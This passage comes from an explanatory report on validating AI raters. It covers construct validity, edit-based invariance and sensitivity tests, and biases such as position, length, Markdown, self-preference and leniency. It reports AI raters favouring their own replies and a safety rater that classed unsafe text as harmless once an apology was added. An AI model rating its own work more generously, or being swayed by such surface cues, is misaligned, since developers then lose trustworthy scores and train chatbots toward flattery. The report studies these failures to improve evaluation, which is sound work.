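None of the five benchmarks in Section 5 is a fully adequate standard for the advice rater. Psychologists face the same difficulty with tests of anxiety or intelligence, because no single observation settles how anxious or intelligent somebody is. They can compare the test with many different observations, none of which has to be perfect.

### Validation without a perfect standard

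Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain construct validation with an imaginary test, X. Scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but anyone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat more over a failed exam.

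Cronbach and Meehl then add further results. X correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the person is, and at 0.55 with how much electric shocks disrupt the person's thinking. It has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, although we would expect it to correlate with them if it measured academic ambition. The missing correlations are as informative as the others because they are evidence against that rival explanation.

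Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the expected relationships between a construct, other constructs and things people can observe. Trochim's *The Nomological Network* translates the term as "lawful network". On this approach, a measure has construct validity to the extent that its scores follow those relationships.

A network for the advice rater might include these predictions:

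- Replies by experienced counsellors score higher on average than replies by trainees.
- A reply scores lower after someone adds a false statement about tenancy law to it.
- Scores are related to how people are doing a year later.
- Scores hardly depend on spelling, or on whether the partner is called Tom or Tariq.

No single prediction is decisive. Experienced counsellors sometimes give bad advice, so a rater that always scored them above trainees would be suspect. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about a scale that measures attitudes to the church, which should only roughly distinguish churchgoers from other people.

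Correlations with other measures can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the intended quality. Suppose developers define the soundness of advice as independent of its warmth, but an AI rater's soundness scores correlate at 0.4 with warmth. Then at least 16% of the variance in the scores (0.4 squared) has nothing to do with soundness. If the scores also correlate at 0.6 with an imperfect but relevant measure, such as a count of sensible suggestions, then about 36% of the variance probably does reflect soundness. The true share would lie between 36% and 84%. The lower limit is less certain, because the scores and the count might both reflect something irrelevant, such as the length of the reply.

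This approach also explains how a measure can become better than the standard that first supported it. At first, people had reason to trust mercury thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. But thermometers gave more regular results than touch. For instance, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later worked out why mercury expands with heat, and nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. Cronbach and Meehl describe intelligence tests in the same way. Psychologists first valued the tests for agreeing with teachers, but later trusted them over teachers who called a high-scoring child stupid. This example is less convincing, because the teachers may have seen something the tests did not measure, and there is no equivalent of a melting point to show which was right.

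An AI rater could surpass its human benchmark in the same way, but greater consistency would not be enough. Its scores would have to show regularities that human ratings lack, such as a closer relationship with later outcomes.

The method has weaknesses. If an expected correlation doesn't appear, the problem may be the AI rater, the other measure or the theory of what good advice does. Also, only people who accept the network will find the evidence convincing. In Section 4, Eva and Farid disagreed about whether "better off" means calmer or on better terms with family. If the advice rater gave calming replies higher scores, Eva would count that as evidence for the rater, but Farid wouldn't.

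### Correlation and cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By their account, the validity theory of the time emphasized meaning and correlation rather than existence and causes. Under their definition, validity depends on the test and the attribute, while the definition in Section 1 ties it to a stated use, as a later section explains.

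The two approaches differ most clearly when a rater gives the right scores for the wrong reason. Suppose the longer replies in a company's test set happen to be sounder, and an AI rater scores replies only by their length. Its scores would correlate with soundness and with the later effects of sound advice, and these correlations would seem to confirm much of the network. On the causal view, the rater doesn't measure soundness, because soundness has no effect on its scores. Someone following Cronbach and Meehl could reach the same conclusion by comparing long and short replies that are equally sound, but they would have to think of making that comparison.

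*The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* (McCullough, 2017) distinguishes cases where a trait exists but may not cause the readings from cases where it isn't clear that the trait exists. Both doubts apply to the advice rater. "Better off a year later" may be a single label that a company has given to a loose collection of calm, money and family ties. What happens next year also can't cause a score today, so the score can at most respond to something the reply already has, such as a tendency to help people in the reader's position. If the scores respond to something else, the rater might still make useful forecasts, but it would not be measuring the quality of the advice.

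The causal definition doesn't include a procedure for checking whether a test meets it, so researchers still need evidence of the kind that Cronbach and Meehl describe. But it suggests a particularly direct way to get evidence, which is to change the attribute, keep everything else the same and check whether the score changes.

### Warmth and soundness in one table

Correlations alone can reveal one common fault if researchers measure more than one quality. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait–multimethod table, which contains the correlations between at least two qualities, each measured by at least two methods. Scores for the same quality should correlate across methods (convergent evidence), and they should correlate more strongly than scores for different qualities do (discriminant evidence).

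Suppose people and two AI raters score the same replies for warmth and for soundness of advice. The correlations in the table are invented.

| Scores compared | What they share | Rater F | Rater G |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's warmth and AI's warmth | Quality | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| People's soundness and AI's soundness | Quality | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| People's warmth and people's soundness | Method | 0.25 | 0.25 |
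| AI's warmth and AI's soundness | Method | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| People's warmth and AI's soundness | Neither | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| People's soundness and AI's warmth | Neither | 0.20 | 0.57 |

A validation study that reported only the first two rows would find no difference between the raters. The other rows support Rater F, whose scores correlate much more strongly with people's scores for the same quality than with anything else. Rater G's scores for the two qualities are nearly interchangeable, at 0.90. Its soundness scores are even closer to people's warmth scores (0.66) than to their soundness scores (0.60). This pattern reveals halo, a general impression that spills over into scores for separate qualities. A company that used Rater G to check for sound advice would be rewarding warmth as well. (A later section reports how much halo researchers have measured in AI essay scoring.)

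The table is less useful if people have the same halo effect. In Section 1, Ana, Ben and Chloe liked the warm reply that urged an ultimatum and overrated it. With a panel like that, all six correlations might be high, and we couldn't tell whether the raters shared a halo effect or warm replies really were sounder. Adding replies that are warm but foolish, or curt but wise, would help separate these explanations, but someone would first have to establish which replies were foolish.

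The methods should also be as independent as possible. Language models learn from human writing, and often from human ratings, so people and AI raters may share faults. A third method, such as a checklist of factual errors and missing safety warnings, would make the table more informative.

### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

A more direct test is to edit the items. In their August 2026 preprint, which Section 1 introduced, Chen and colleagues argue that a valid rater's verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the construct alone and change when an edit alters it. They define one score for each requirement:

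invariance = share of construct-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of construct-changing edits after which the verdict changes

Both scores are necessary. The stuck thermometer from Section 1 would have an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while a rater that reverses its verdict after any edit would have an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The two scores average 0.5 in both cases, so the average can't distinguish these failures. Sensitivity also counts changes in the wrong direction, so a study of the advice rater should check separately that its scores fall when a reply gets worse.

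Whether an edit changes the quality being measured depends on what the rater is asked to judge. Rewriting a sentence in a formal style changes its tone but not whether it overstates the evidence. The size of an edit is an unreliable guide, because changing "some" to "all" can alter a claim more than rewriting a whole paragraph.

Chen and colleagues studied overclaiming, where a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some of their edits widened a claim's scope, for example by extending it from one group of people to everyone. Others made the claim stronger, for example by removing "may" or adding "substantially". As controls, they changed the format, formality, clause order or length while trying to keep the claim the same.

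People decided which edits had changed the correct verdict. If a model had decided, a blind spot that it shared with the AI raters could have distorted the result. The procedure had four steps:

1. A language model edited each sentence.
2. A model from a different family checked that the facts were the same and that only the intended feature had changed.
3. Three people independently compared the original with the edited version, without knowing which was which, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence supported.
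4. AI raters from other model families graded the sentences.

The annotators labelled 478 pairs, and any two annotators agreed on 85.2% of the pairs on average. Chen and colleagues kept the pairs for which most annotators confirmed the intended effect, which left 246 edits that changed the verdict and 96 that didn't. They also dropped any type of edit for which annotators agreed on fewer than 75% of the pairs.

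The test covered seven AI raters from seven companies and four domains, according to the preprint, which doesn't list the domains. Each rater gave grades, and the researchers chose the cut-off that turned these grades into verdicts. A stricter cut-off can raise invariance but lower sensitivity, so they compared the raters at cut-offs where invariance was at least 0.90. As reported in Section 1, average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, 0.561, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout the lowest, 0.093.

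Raters did better on scope (0.383) than on strength (0.262). They were most sensitive to broader quantifiers and extensions to new domains (0.445 each) and least sensitive to deleted hedges such as "may" (0.210). Chen and colleagues had expected this, because deleting a hedge leaves a fluent sentence with no sign that anything is missing. If that explanation is right, the advice rater might be especially likely to overlook omissions, such as a missing warning about confronting a violent partner.

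The invariance figure is probably too favourable because the remaining controls don't test length, which other studies have found to affect AI raters. Both types of control that lengthened sentences fell below the 75% bar, partly because the model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. A filter removed most of that problem, but one annotator still thought that describing something more precisely changes the claim.

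The experiment covered only overclaiming, so the 0.319 may not carry over to the advice rater, which might be more or less sensitive to a dangerous suggestion than these raters were to a missing "may". The argument for measuring both scores doesn't depend on which quality is being rated. Chen and colleagues also predict that averaging several raters would raise invariance without necessarily raising sensitivity, but they hadn't yet tested this.

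Edits of this kind could test whether the advice rater catches clear mistakes. Developers could add a false statement that a lease can be ended without penalty, or remove a correct emergency number, and check whether the score falls. People can judge these changes more reliably than they can forecast a reply's effects over a whole year. The method is less useful for the advice to stop writing to a sister who doesn't answer, because people disagree about whether adding it would make a reply better or worse. Changes in warmth are also hard to classify, because removing kind words leaves the suggestions unchanged, but kindness may itself help the reader and so be part of the quality the rater is meant to measure.

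### What surface features can reproduce

Human ratings used for validation need a check of their own. If simple features such as length predict them well, an AI rater that responds only to those features will agree with people too. Chen and colleagues call the room for a more informative result validation power:

validation power = human ceiling − best agreement reached from surface features alone

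The human ceiling here estimates how well people can reproduce the labels. The surface predictors are simple statistical models. One uses only length, another counts features such as punctuation, digits, capitals and hedging words, and a third uses short strings of characters. None is given the question or evidence that a person would need to judge the answer properly.

On MT-Bench, the best surface agreement is 67.4% (Section 1), compared with 50% for guessing. If people can reproduce 80% of the votes, an AI rater that matches 70% may look good even though it is only 2.6 percentage points better than a predictor that can't assess whether an answer is correct.

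The comparison somewhat favours the predictors because they learned from other votes in the same collection, and an AI rater may not have seen those votes. The strings of characters are also long enough to contain short words, so "surface" includes a little content.

Removing one surface cue can introduce another. RewardBench, a collection for testing reward models, was designed to prevent models from succeeding by preferring longer answers. But Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter answer was correct for 59.7% of its pairs. RM-Bench did better by presenting each pair in three styles, and surface features reproduced only 54.7% of its labels.

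The advice rater's developers could run the same check on counsellors' ratings. If a reply's length and number of sympathetic phrases predicted those ratings almost as well as the advice rater did, the rater's agreement with counsellors would be poor evidence that it responds to the advice itself. The developers could then collect ratings of replies that are similar in length and tone but differ in their suggestions.

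### A capable rater answering the wrong question

An AI rater can also follow its instructions and still measure the wrong construct because its developers asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) documents such a mistake in the author's own earlier research.

In these experiments, three AI agents planned a trip together, but the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. Rodrigues tested whether the error would spread if the agents could read each other's messages. The AI rater, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, received six correct facts and flagged any that an agent's message contradicted. It flagged 28.9% of the facts on average when the agents did not communicate and 55.4% when they received all messages. Rodrigues concluded that communication had spread the error.

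One study was about false beliefs that agents had adopted, but its instructions asked the rater to flag any statement incompatible with the task. The rater therefore flagged messages such as "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". The message mentions the wrong city, but the agent was correctly reporting a colleague's mistake.

Rodrigues then had three AI raters from different companies relabel the saved messages. For each fact, each rater classified whether the agent had asserted a wrong value, attributed a wrong value to someone else, asserted a correct value or not mentioned the fact. The table shows the average share of facts in each category.

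| Measure | No messages shared | All messages shared | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value asserted | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 |
| Wrong value mentioned in either way | 27.3% | 47.3% | +20.0 |
| Flagged by the original rater | 28.9% | 55.4% | +26.5 |

The new raters largely reproduced the original increase when Rodrigues counted every mention. When Rodrigues counted only assertions, the increase disappeared, leaving a small fall within the margin of error. Of 50 messages from agents that had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed that destination to another source, one gave the correct destination, and none asserted the wrong one.

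Agreement between raters would not have exposed the error. The original rater agreed well with the new ones on which facts a message mentioned wrongly (kappa 0.71), because they were answering the same question. The error also created a difference between the conditions, because sharing messages gave agents more mistakes to report.

The new labels also need checking, because they all come from AI raters and human labels for a sample of 120 messages were still pending. The main comparison included only ten trials with shared messages, and the agents had instructions to point out conflicts, which probably made them report more errors. To test whether the new measure could detect assertions, Rodrigues compared teams with and without the planted errors. The measure was 12 points higher with the errors, but 97% of that increase came from the booking agent, which had been told to state the wrong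 details. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the raters would recognise another agent adopting them.

In further trials in November 2026, sharing messages lowered the proportion of wrong assertions by 5.1 points when both AI raters had to agree on a label, but raised it by 1.6 points when one rater was enough. Some errors may therefore have spread, though the increase is far smaller than the original 26.5 points.

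The advice rater could also mistake mentioning a bad idea for endorsing it. A chatbot might write, "Your friend suggested reading his messages, but I wouldn't do that." A rater that looked for harmful suggestions could mark this reply down, even though the advice is good. Training on such scores would teach the chatbot to avoid mentioning bad ideas, even when the user needs to hear why they are bad.

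### How thoroughly researchers check

Chehbouni and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI raters relies too heavily on convergent validity, chiefly correlations with human scores (see Section 1), and on face validity, meaning that the results look plausible. For instance, some studies ask AI raters to explain their scores and check whether the explanations are coherent, but a coherent explanation may have little to do with how the model arrived at the score.

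Their examples show that even the convergent evidence can be weaker than it looks. For SummEval, the collection of rated summaries from Section 2, people scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries. Later studies gave AI raters different definitions of fluency or none, used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and often presented one summary at a time. A correlation between the human and AI scores doesn't show that people and AI raters were assessing the same quality.

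Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that AI raters often follow their own interpretation of a criterion and mix up separate criteria such as fluency and relevance, as Rater G did with warmth and soundness. In another study they cite, adding an apology to unsafe text could lead a safety rater to classify it as harmless. A correlation with human scores might not reveal these failures.

Their review covered commonly cited papers and was not exhaustive, so it can't show how common the problem is across the field. But two recent studies give their finding some support. The benchmark of chatbots' social behaviour in Section 2 and the study of disempowering conversations in Section 5 both validated their AI raters mainly by comparison with human labels. Chen and colleagues found no earlier study that measured invariance and sensitivity together for AI raters, although they cite one that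 inserted perceptual errors into responses and found that a rater failed to mark those responses down. Zhu's science answers, which have known verdicts, are another exception to the pattern.

The criticism also applies to measures that don't use AI. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown. Replacing an AI rater with a questionnaire or a panel of people would not avoid the problem.

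Agreement with people still has value despite this criticism. If the advice rater's scores had no relationship with the ratings of careful counsellors, its developers would need a very good explanation. But many studies lack a comparison that could have shown that the rater was measuring something else. Some of these comparisons take little extra work. Developers who already have counsellors rating 200 replies for soundness could ask them to rate warmth as well, which would be enough to distinguish Rater F from Rater G.

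## Systematic errors of AI raters that agreement conceals

An AI rater can measure roughly the right quality and still make errors that are mostly in the same direction. An average agreement rate hides these errors because it shows only how often the rater differs from people, not in which direction or on which replies.

Suppose people call 60% of chatbot P's replies good and 50% of chatbot Q's. Rater H reverses the human verdict on a random 10% of replies. It approves 58% of P's replies and 50% of Q's, so the gap narrows but P stays ahead. Rater J makes no errors on P's replies but approves 40% of Q's bad replies because they are long. It approves 60% of P's replies and 70% of Q's. If each chatbot wrote the same number of replies, both raters agree with people 90% of the time, yet J ranks Q above P. Rating more replies would only make J's wrong ranking look more certain. In training, H's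 errors would mostly slow learning, while J's would teach the chatbot to write longer replies.

### Position

In a pairwise comparison, the order of the two responses can change which one the model picks, especially when they are close in quality. Researchers isolate this effect by showing the model every pair in both orders. Each response then comes first once, so an unbiased rater picks the first position half the time.

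*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran this test on 21 AI raters using MT-Bench. The share of wins for one position differed from 50% by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (12.5 points) also had test–retest reliability above 0.95. A rater can be both biased and reliable, because one that always picked the first response would have perfect test–retest reliability.

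The size of the bias also depends on the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a modest 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a strong preference for the second position on SummEval, the collection of rated summaries. Reversing the order there gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs. In 794 of them the model had picked whichever summary came second, and in only one had it picked the first both times. Summaries of the same article may be near-ties more often than chatbot answers are. (Counting every verdict that changes on reversal, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) does, gives larger figures, such as 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but includes noise. A later section treats it as a consistency test.)

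Position bias cancels on average if the answers are shown in both orders or in a random order, but not if the order is fixed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) lists this among its limitations, because its main comparisons always put the reference answer first. Scoring items one at a time doesn't fully avoid the bias, since the prompt still has to list the possible scores in some order. Xu and colleagues test for this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* by rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in every position.

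### Length and style

Longer answers often contain more useful material, so a model trained on human preferences may come to treat length itself as a sign of quality. It may do the same with Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and bullet lists. Testing for either bias requires pairs of answers that differ in that one feature but in nothing that affects their quality.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built such pairs. In some, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. In others, the two answers had the same content, but one was in Markdown and the other in plain prose. The right verdict was always a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or Markdown answer minus the share for the other, so it runs from −1 to 1.

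| AI rater | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The last two models date from 2024 and the others from 2025. Each length score is based on 50 pairs and could easily be off by 0.2, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may be due to chance. In 25 other pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and each of the five raters chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

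Norman and colleagues tested 21 raters, including the same five models, and found almost no length bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01 for any rater. Both results could be right, because differences in quality decide many verdicts in ordinary pairs and may offset a bias toward longer answers, whereas Soumik's pairs lacked those differences. A company choosing between two equally good chatbots, one wordier than the other, is closer to Soumik's case.

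Four of the five AI raters preferred Markdown more strongly than two human annotators did. The annotators, who looked at 30 of the style pairs, chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four raters chose it 73–97% of the time. The fifth rater, GPT-4o, was close to the annotators at 53%.

### Self-preference

Earlier research found that models can recognise their own text and favour it. Shared mistakes may also cause this preference, because a model that gets a fact wrong tends to accept answers containing the same error, and its own answers are most likely to contain it.

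A model may rate its own work highly because of self-preference or because it rates all work generously. Afrasyab's July 2026 preprint, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, separated the two explanations. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 health conversations, and four models replied to the rest. The same four models then judged whether each of the 200 replies handled the missing information appropriately, for instance by asking a question instead of giving a confident answer.

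GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three raters approved 70% of them. But GPT-5.5 also approved the other models' replies about 5 points more often than the other raters did. Subtracting this general leniency from the 16-point gap leaves 11 points of extra approval for its own replies. The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 4 for Grok 4.3 and −2 for Claude Opus 4.8. The extra approval was statistically significant across the four models together (p = 0.04) but not for GPT-5.5 alone. Because the study included only one model per company, the results could reflect a preference for a familiar style rather than for a model's own replies.

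Even so, the effect was large enough to change a ranking. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models when it was the only judge and third when all four judged. It classed 14% of its own replies as overconfident, while the other three models classed 30% of them that way.

### Leniency and its opposite

A rater that looks for faults and finds none approves the item. Every fault it overlooks therefore becomes an error in the same direction.

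In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models each write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge whether the feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. The AI raters typically approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

High agreement concealed the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A rater with those rates would agree with the experts on about 91% of items, slightly less than one that approved everything (92.5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any model, but approved only 83.8% of the valid feedback, so its agreement would be about 82%. A team that selected raters by agreement would therefore drop the model that caught the most invalid feedback. The study covers a single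 difficult task, and its newest models date from 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also too lenient on Zhu's science answers, but far less so (Section 1).

Afrasyab's medical study found that newer models were lenient raters, though how lenient depends on which clinician sets the standard. Two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. The AI raters approved 66–84% of these replies, compared with 52% for the stricter clinician and 70% for the other. All four AI raters were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician, and Grok 4.3 was slightly stricter. The kappa between the clinicians was only 0.47. Some of the test items were also poor, because deleting text from the prompts often cut a word in half or left a request that needed no medical caution, such as rewriting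 a text. On the 28 replies to prompts that Afrasyab considered sound, the gap between the AI raters and the human majority was wider.

AI raters are sometimes harsher than people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive 2026 models rate items that people had already rated with the same rubrics. On six of the seven collections with graded scales, all three models gave lower scores on average than people did. This may be because human raters follow conventions the rubric doesn't mention, such as treating 4 out of 5 as the normal score for decent work. AI raters may tend to be lenient on yes-or-no checks for faults and harsh on graded scales, but these few studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

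### Severity, version changes and halo in essay scoring

The most thorough evidence on severity comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay-scoring audit from Section 1. This August 2026 preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, but its sole author, Sunkavalli, fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve models from four companies scored 1,400 English essays and 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam marked from 0 to 1,000.

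On the ENEM essays, the most and least severe raters were 219 points apart. The table shows four of the twelve.

| AI rater | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

All 12 correlations lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone who chose by correlation would pick Claude Opus 4.6, which marked essays 147 points below the human scores. Those scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who gave them, so they are an unreliable standard for how harsh a rater is, but the 219-point spread between the models doesn't depend on the human scores.

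New versions of a model also changed the scores. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered them by 133 points, and replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. The other three replacements changed scores by −71, +45 and −19 points. A school that switched to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups would see a steep decline in scores even if the students wrote equally well. Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift while agreement with people stayed the same, but agreement changed in four of the five cases. A team that tracked only agreement might notice a change without learning whether scores had risen or fallen. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect every shift except the 19-point one, which needed about 100 essays. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so changes in how it served them may explain part of the shifts.

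Anchor essays, which already have human scores, can help correct some of this. The simplest calibration subtracts the average difference between the rater's scores and human scores on the anchors. With 100 anchors, it reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160, and ten anchors achieved most of that reduction. Before calibration, with a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed essays that had passing human scores in 56% of all cases. Calibration cut this to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. Subtracting a constant can't correct disagreements about particular essays, or a rater that is harsher on strong writing than on weak writing, as happened in two of the four English collections. These calibration tests were not preregistered.

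The audit did not settle whether AI raters show more halo than trained people. The planned comparison suggested that they show somewhat more, but it used AI scores for Portuguese essays and human scores for English ones. When Sunkavalli had the models score the same English essays on the same traits as the people, the direction reversed, and no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli chose this second test after seeing the first result, and the estimates varied greatly with the method of calculation. Asking for each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the halo in six of the cheaper models.

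### Why several models can be unanimously wrong

A panel of models doesn't average out biases that its members share, and models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model marks another's answers, shared errors inflate the scores of weaker models, because the judge accepts mistakes it would make itself. The judge also penalises stronger models when they are right and it is wrong.

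Researchers express the loss of independence as an effective number of raters:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of raters and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten raters count as ten independent raters if *ρ* is 0, and as one if *ρ* is 1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label whether one sentence follows from the other in 1,000 pairs. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine models count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent raters. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would count as fewer than three. The corresponding figure for human votes was 5.8.

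All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item, and their unanimous answers would almost always have been right. Instead, those answers were right 90.9% of the time. "Wrong" means different from the majority of 100 people, so some of these answers may have been defensible.

The same thing happens with recent leading models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 comparisons from RewardBench. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent raters, and joint errors were 7.7 times as common as independence would predict. The correlation barely changed when the researchers adjusted for item difficulty, as measured by how weaker models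 did, which suggests that the errors don't overlap merely because some items are hard for every rater.

Adding weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of raters, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the comparisons, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. Independence helps only if the additional raters are accurate enough. The voting rule also matters. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote of the 14 models rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four models objected to raised that share to 30.9% with little loss of valid feedback, but the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

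When AI raters all agree, that is still some evidence that they are right. In the medical study, the stricter clinician approved 74% of the replies that all four AI raters approved, and none of the six that all four rejected. But a company that counted each rater's approval as independent confirmation would be far too confident.

### Errors that people and models share

Human labels helped expose most of the biases above because people didn't make the same errors as the models, but these labels can't help expose errors that people and models share.

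If an AI rater has the same bias as people, both sets of ratings depend on the true value and the shared bias (*T* and *B* in Section 1) only through their sum. A reply worth 7 that everybody judges correctly therefore gets the same human and AI scores as a reply worth 3 that everybody overrates by 4, and no statistic calculated from those scores can distinguish the two replies.

In the formatting test, Soumik concluded that the AI raters' strong preference for Markdown was a bias rather than a response to better readability, because the human annotators preferred Markdown only weakly. If the annotators had chosen Markdown 90% of the time, the same comparison would have suggested that Markdown makes answers better, but the annotators might instead have shared the AI raters' bias.

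Rao and Callison-Burch found a real case that is equally hard to interpret. On a collection of answers to everyday questions, a baseline that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written each answer matched 68.1% of the human labels. None of the AI raters did significantly better or worse than this baseline. They may have judged the answers on their merits, or they may have recognised ChatGPT's style and favoured it, as the human raters may have done. ChatGPT's answers may also have been better.

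Calibrating an AI rater on human-scored anchor items can't remove a bias it shares with the human raters, because calibration moves its scores towards theirs. If counsellors overrate warm replies, an AI rater of advice calibrated on their scores will keep or acquire that error.

Training on human ratings is one likely source of shared bias. A model trained on ratings like those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments (Section 5), for example, would learn to favour flattery. But people and models can also make the same error without one learning it from the other. When the woman in Section 1 describes her partner as selfish, a counsellor and the advice rater both read only her account. If she has left out that he lost his job, both will tend to overrate a reply that takes her side. Using a different model, even one never trained on human ratings, would not fix this, because it would read the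 same incomplete account.

Researchers can find some biases without human ratings, because some features are by definition irrelevant to quality. Whether a response comes first or second has nothing to do with how good it is, so a preference for one position is an error even if every rater shares it. Warmth, however, may be part of what helps the reader (Section 6). If developers made a reply warmer and both counsellors and the advice rater then scored it two points higher, the developers would know that both respond to warmth, but not whether the woman who receives the warmer reply will have a better year.

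## Consistency checks that need no correct answers

Suppose an AI rater prefers reply A to reply B, but prefers B when the replies appear in the opposite order. If one reply is better, one of the verdicts is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Consistency checks find errors this way without human ratings, so they also work where people share the rater's mistakes.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed the idea for models whose answers people can't check. They looked for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. For example, a team can't win the football World Cup without getting through the group stage, so to be consistent, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through. Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing.

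The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any person. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, this changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record.

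The chess result shows that a model can fail some checks and still be better than any human alternative. The number of failures found depends on how hard researchers look. When Fluri and colleagues searched deliberately for positions that would cause contradictions, they found up to nine times as many as by random sampling. A single contradiction proves that a model has made an error, but a model can pass any number of checks and still make errors.

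### How many errors a contradiction proves

Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of replies in both orders. Each pair has one better reply, and the rater can't declare a tie. If it reverses itself on 20 pairs, exactly one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs is wrong. At least 20 of its 200 verdicts are therefore wrong, or 10%. In general, if *r* is the share of pairs on which the rater reverses itself:

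average error rate ≥ *r* / 2

The average is over both orders. In one fixed order, the rater could get all 20 of those pairs right or all 20 wrong.

The bound is only a minimum, because the rater could also be wrong both times on the other 80 pairs, which would make its error rate 90%. A reversal rate of 20% is consistent with any error rate from 10% to 90%, and a reversal rate of zero is consistent with any error rate.

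### Repeating and rewording the question

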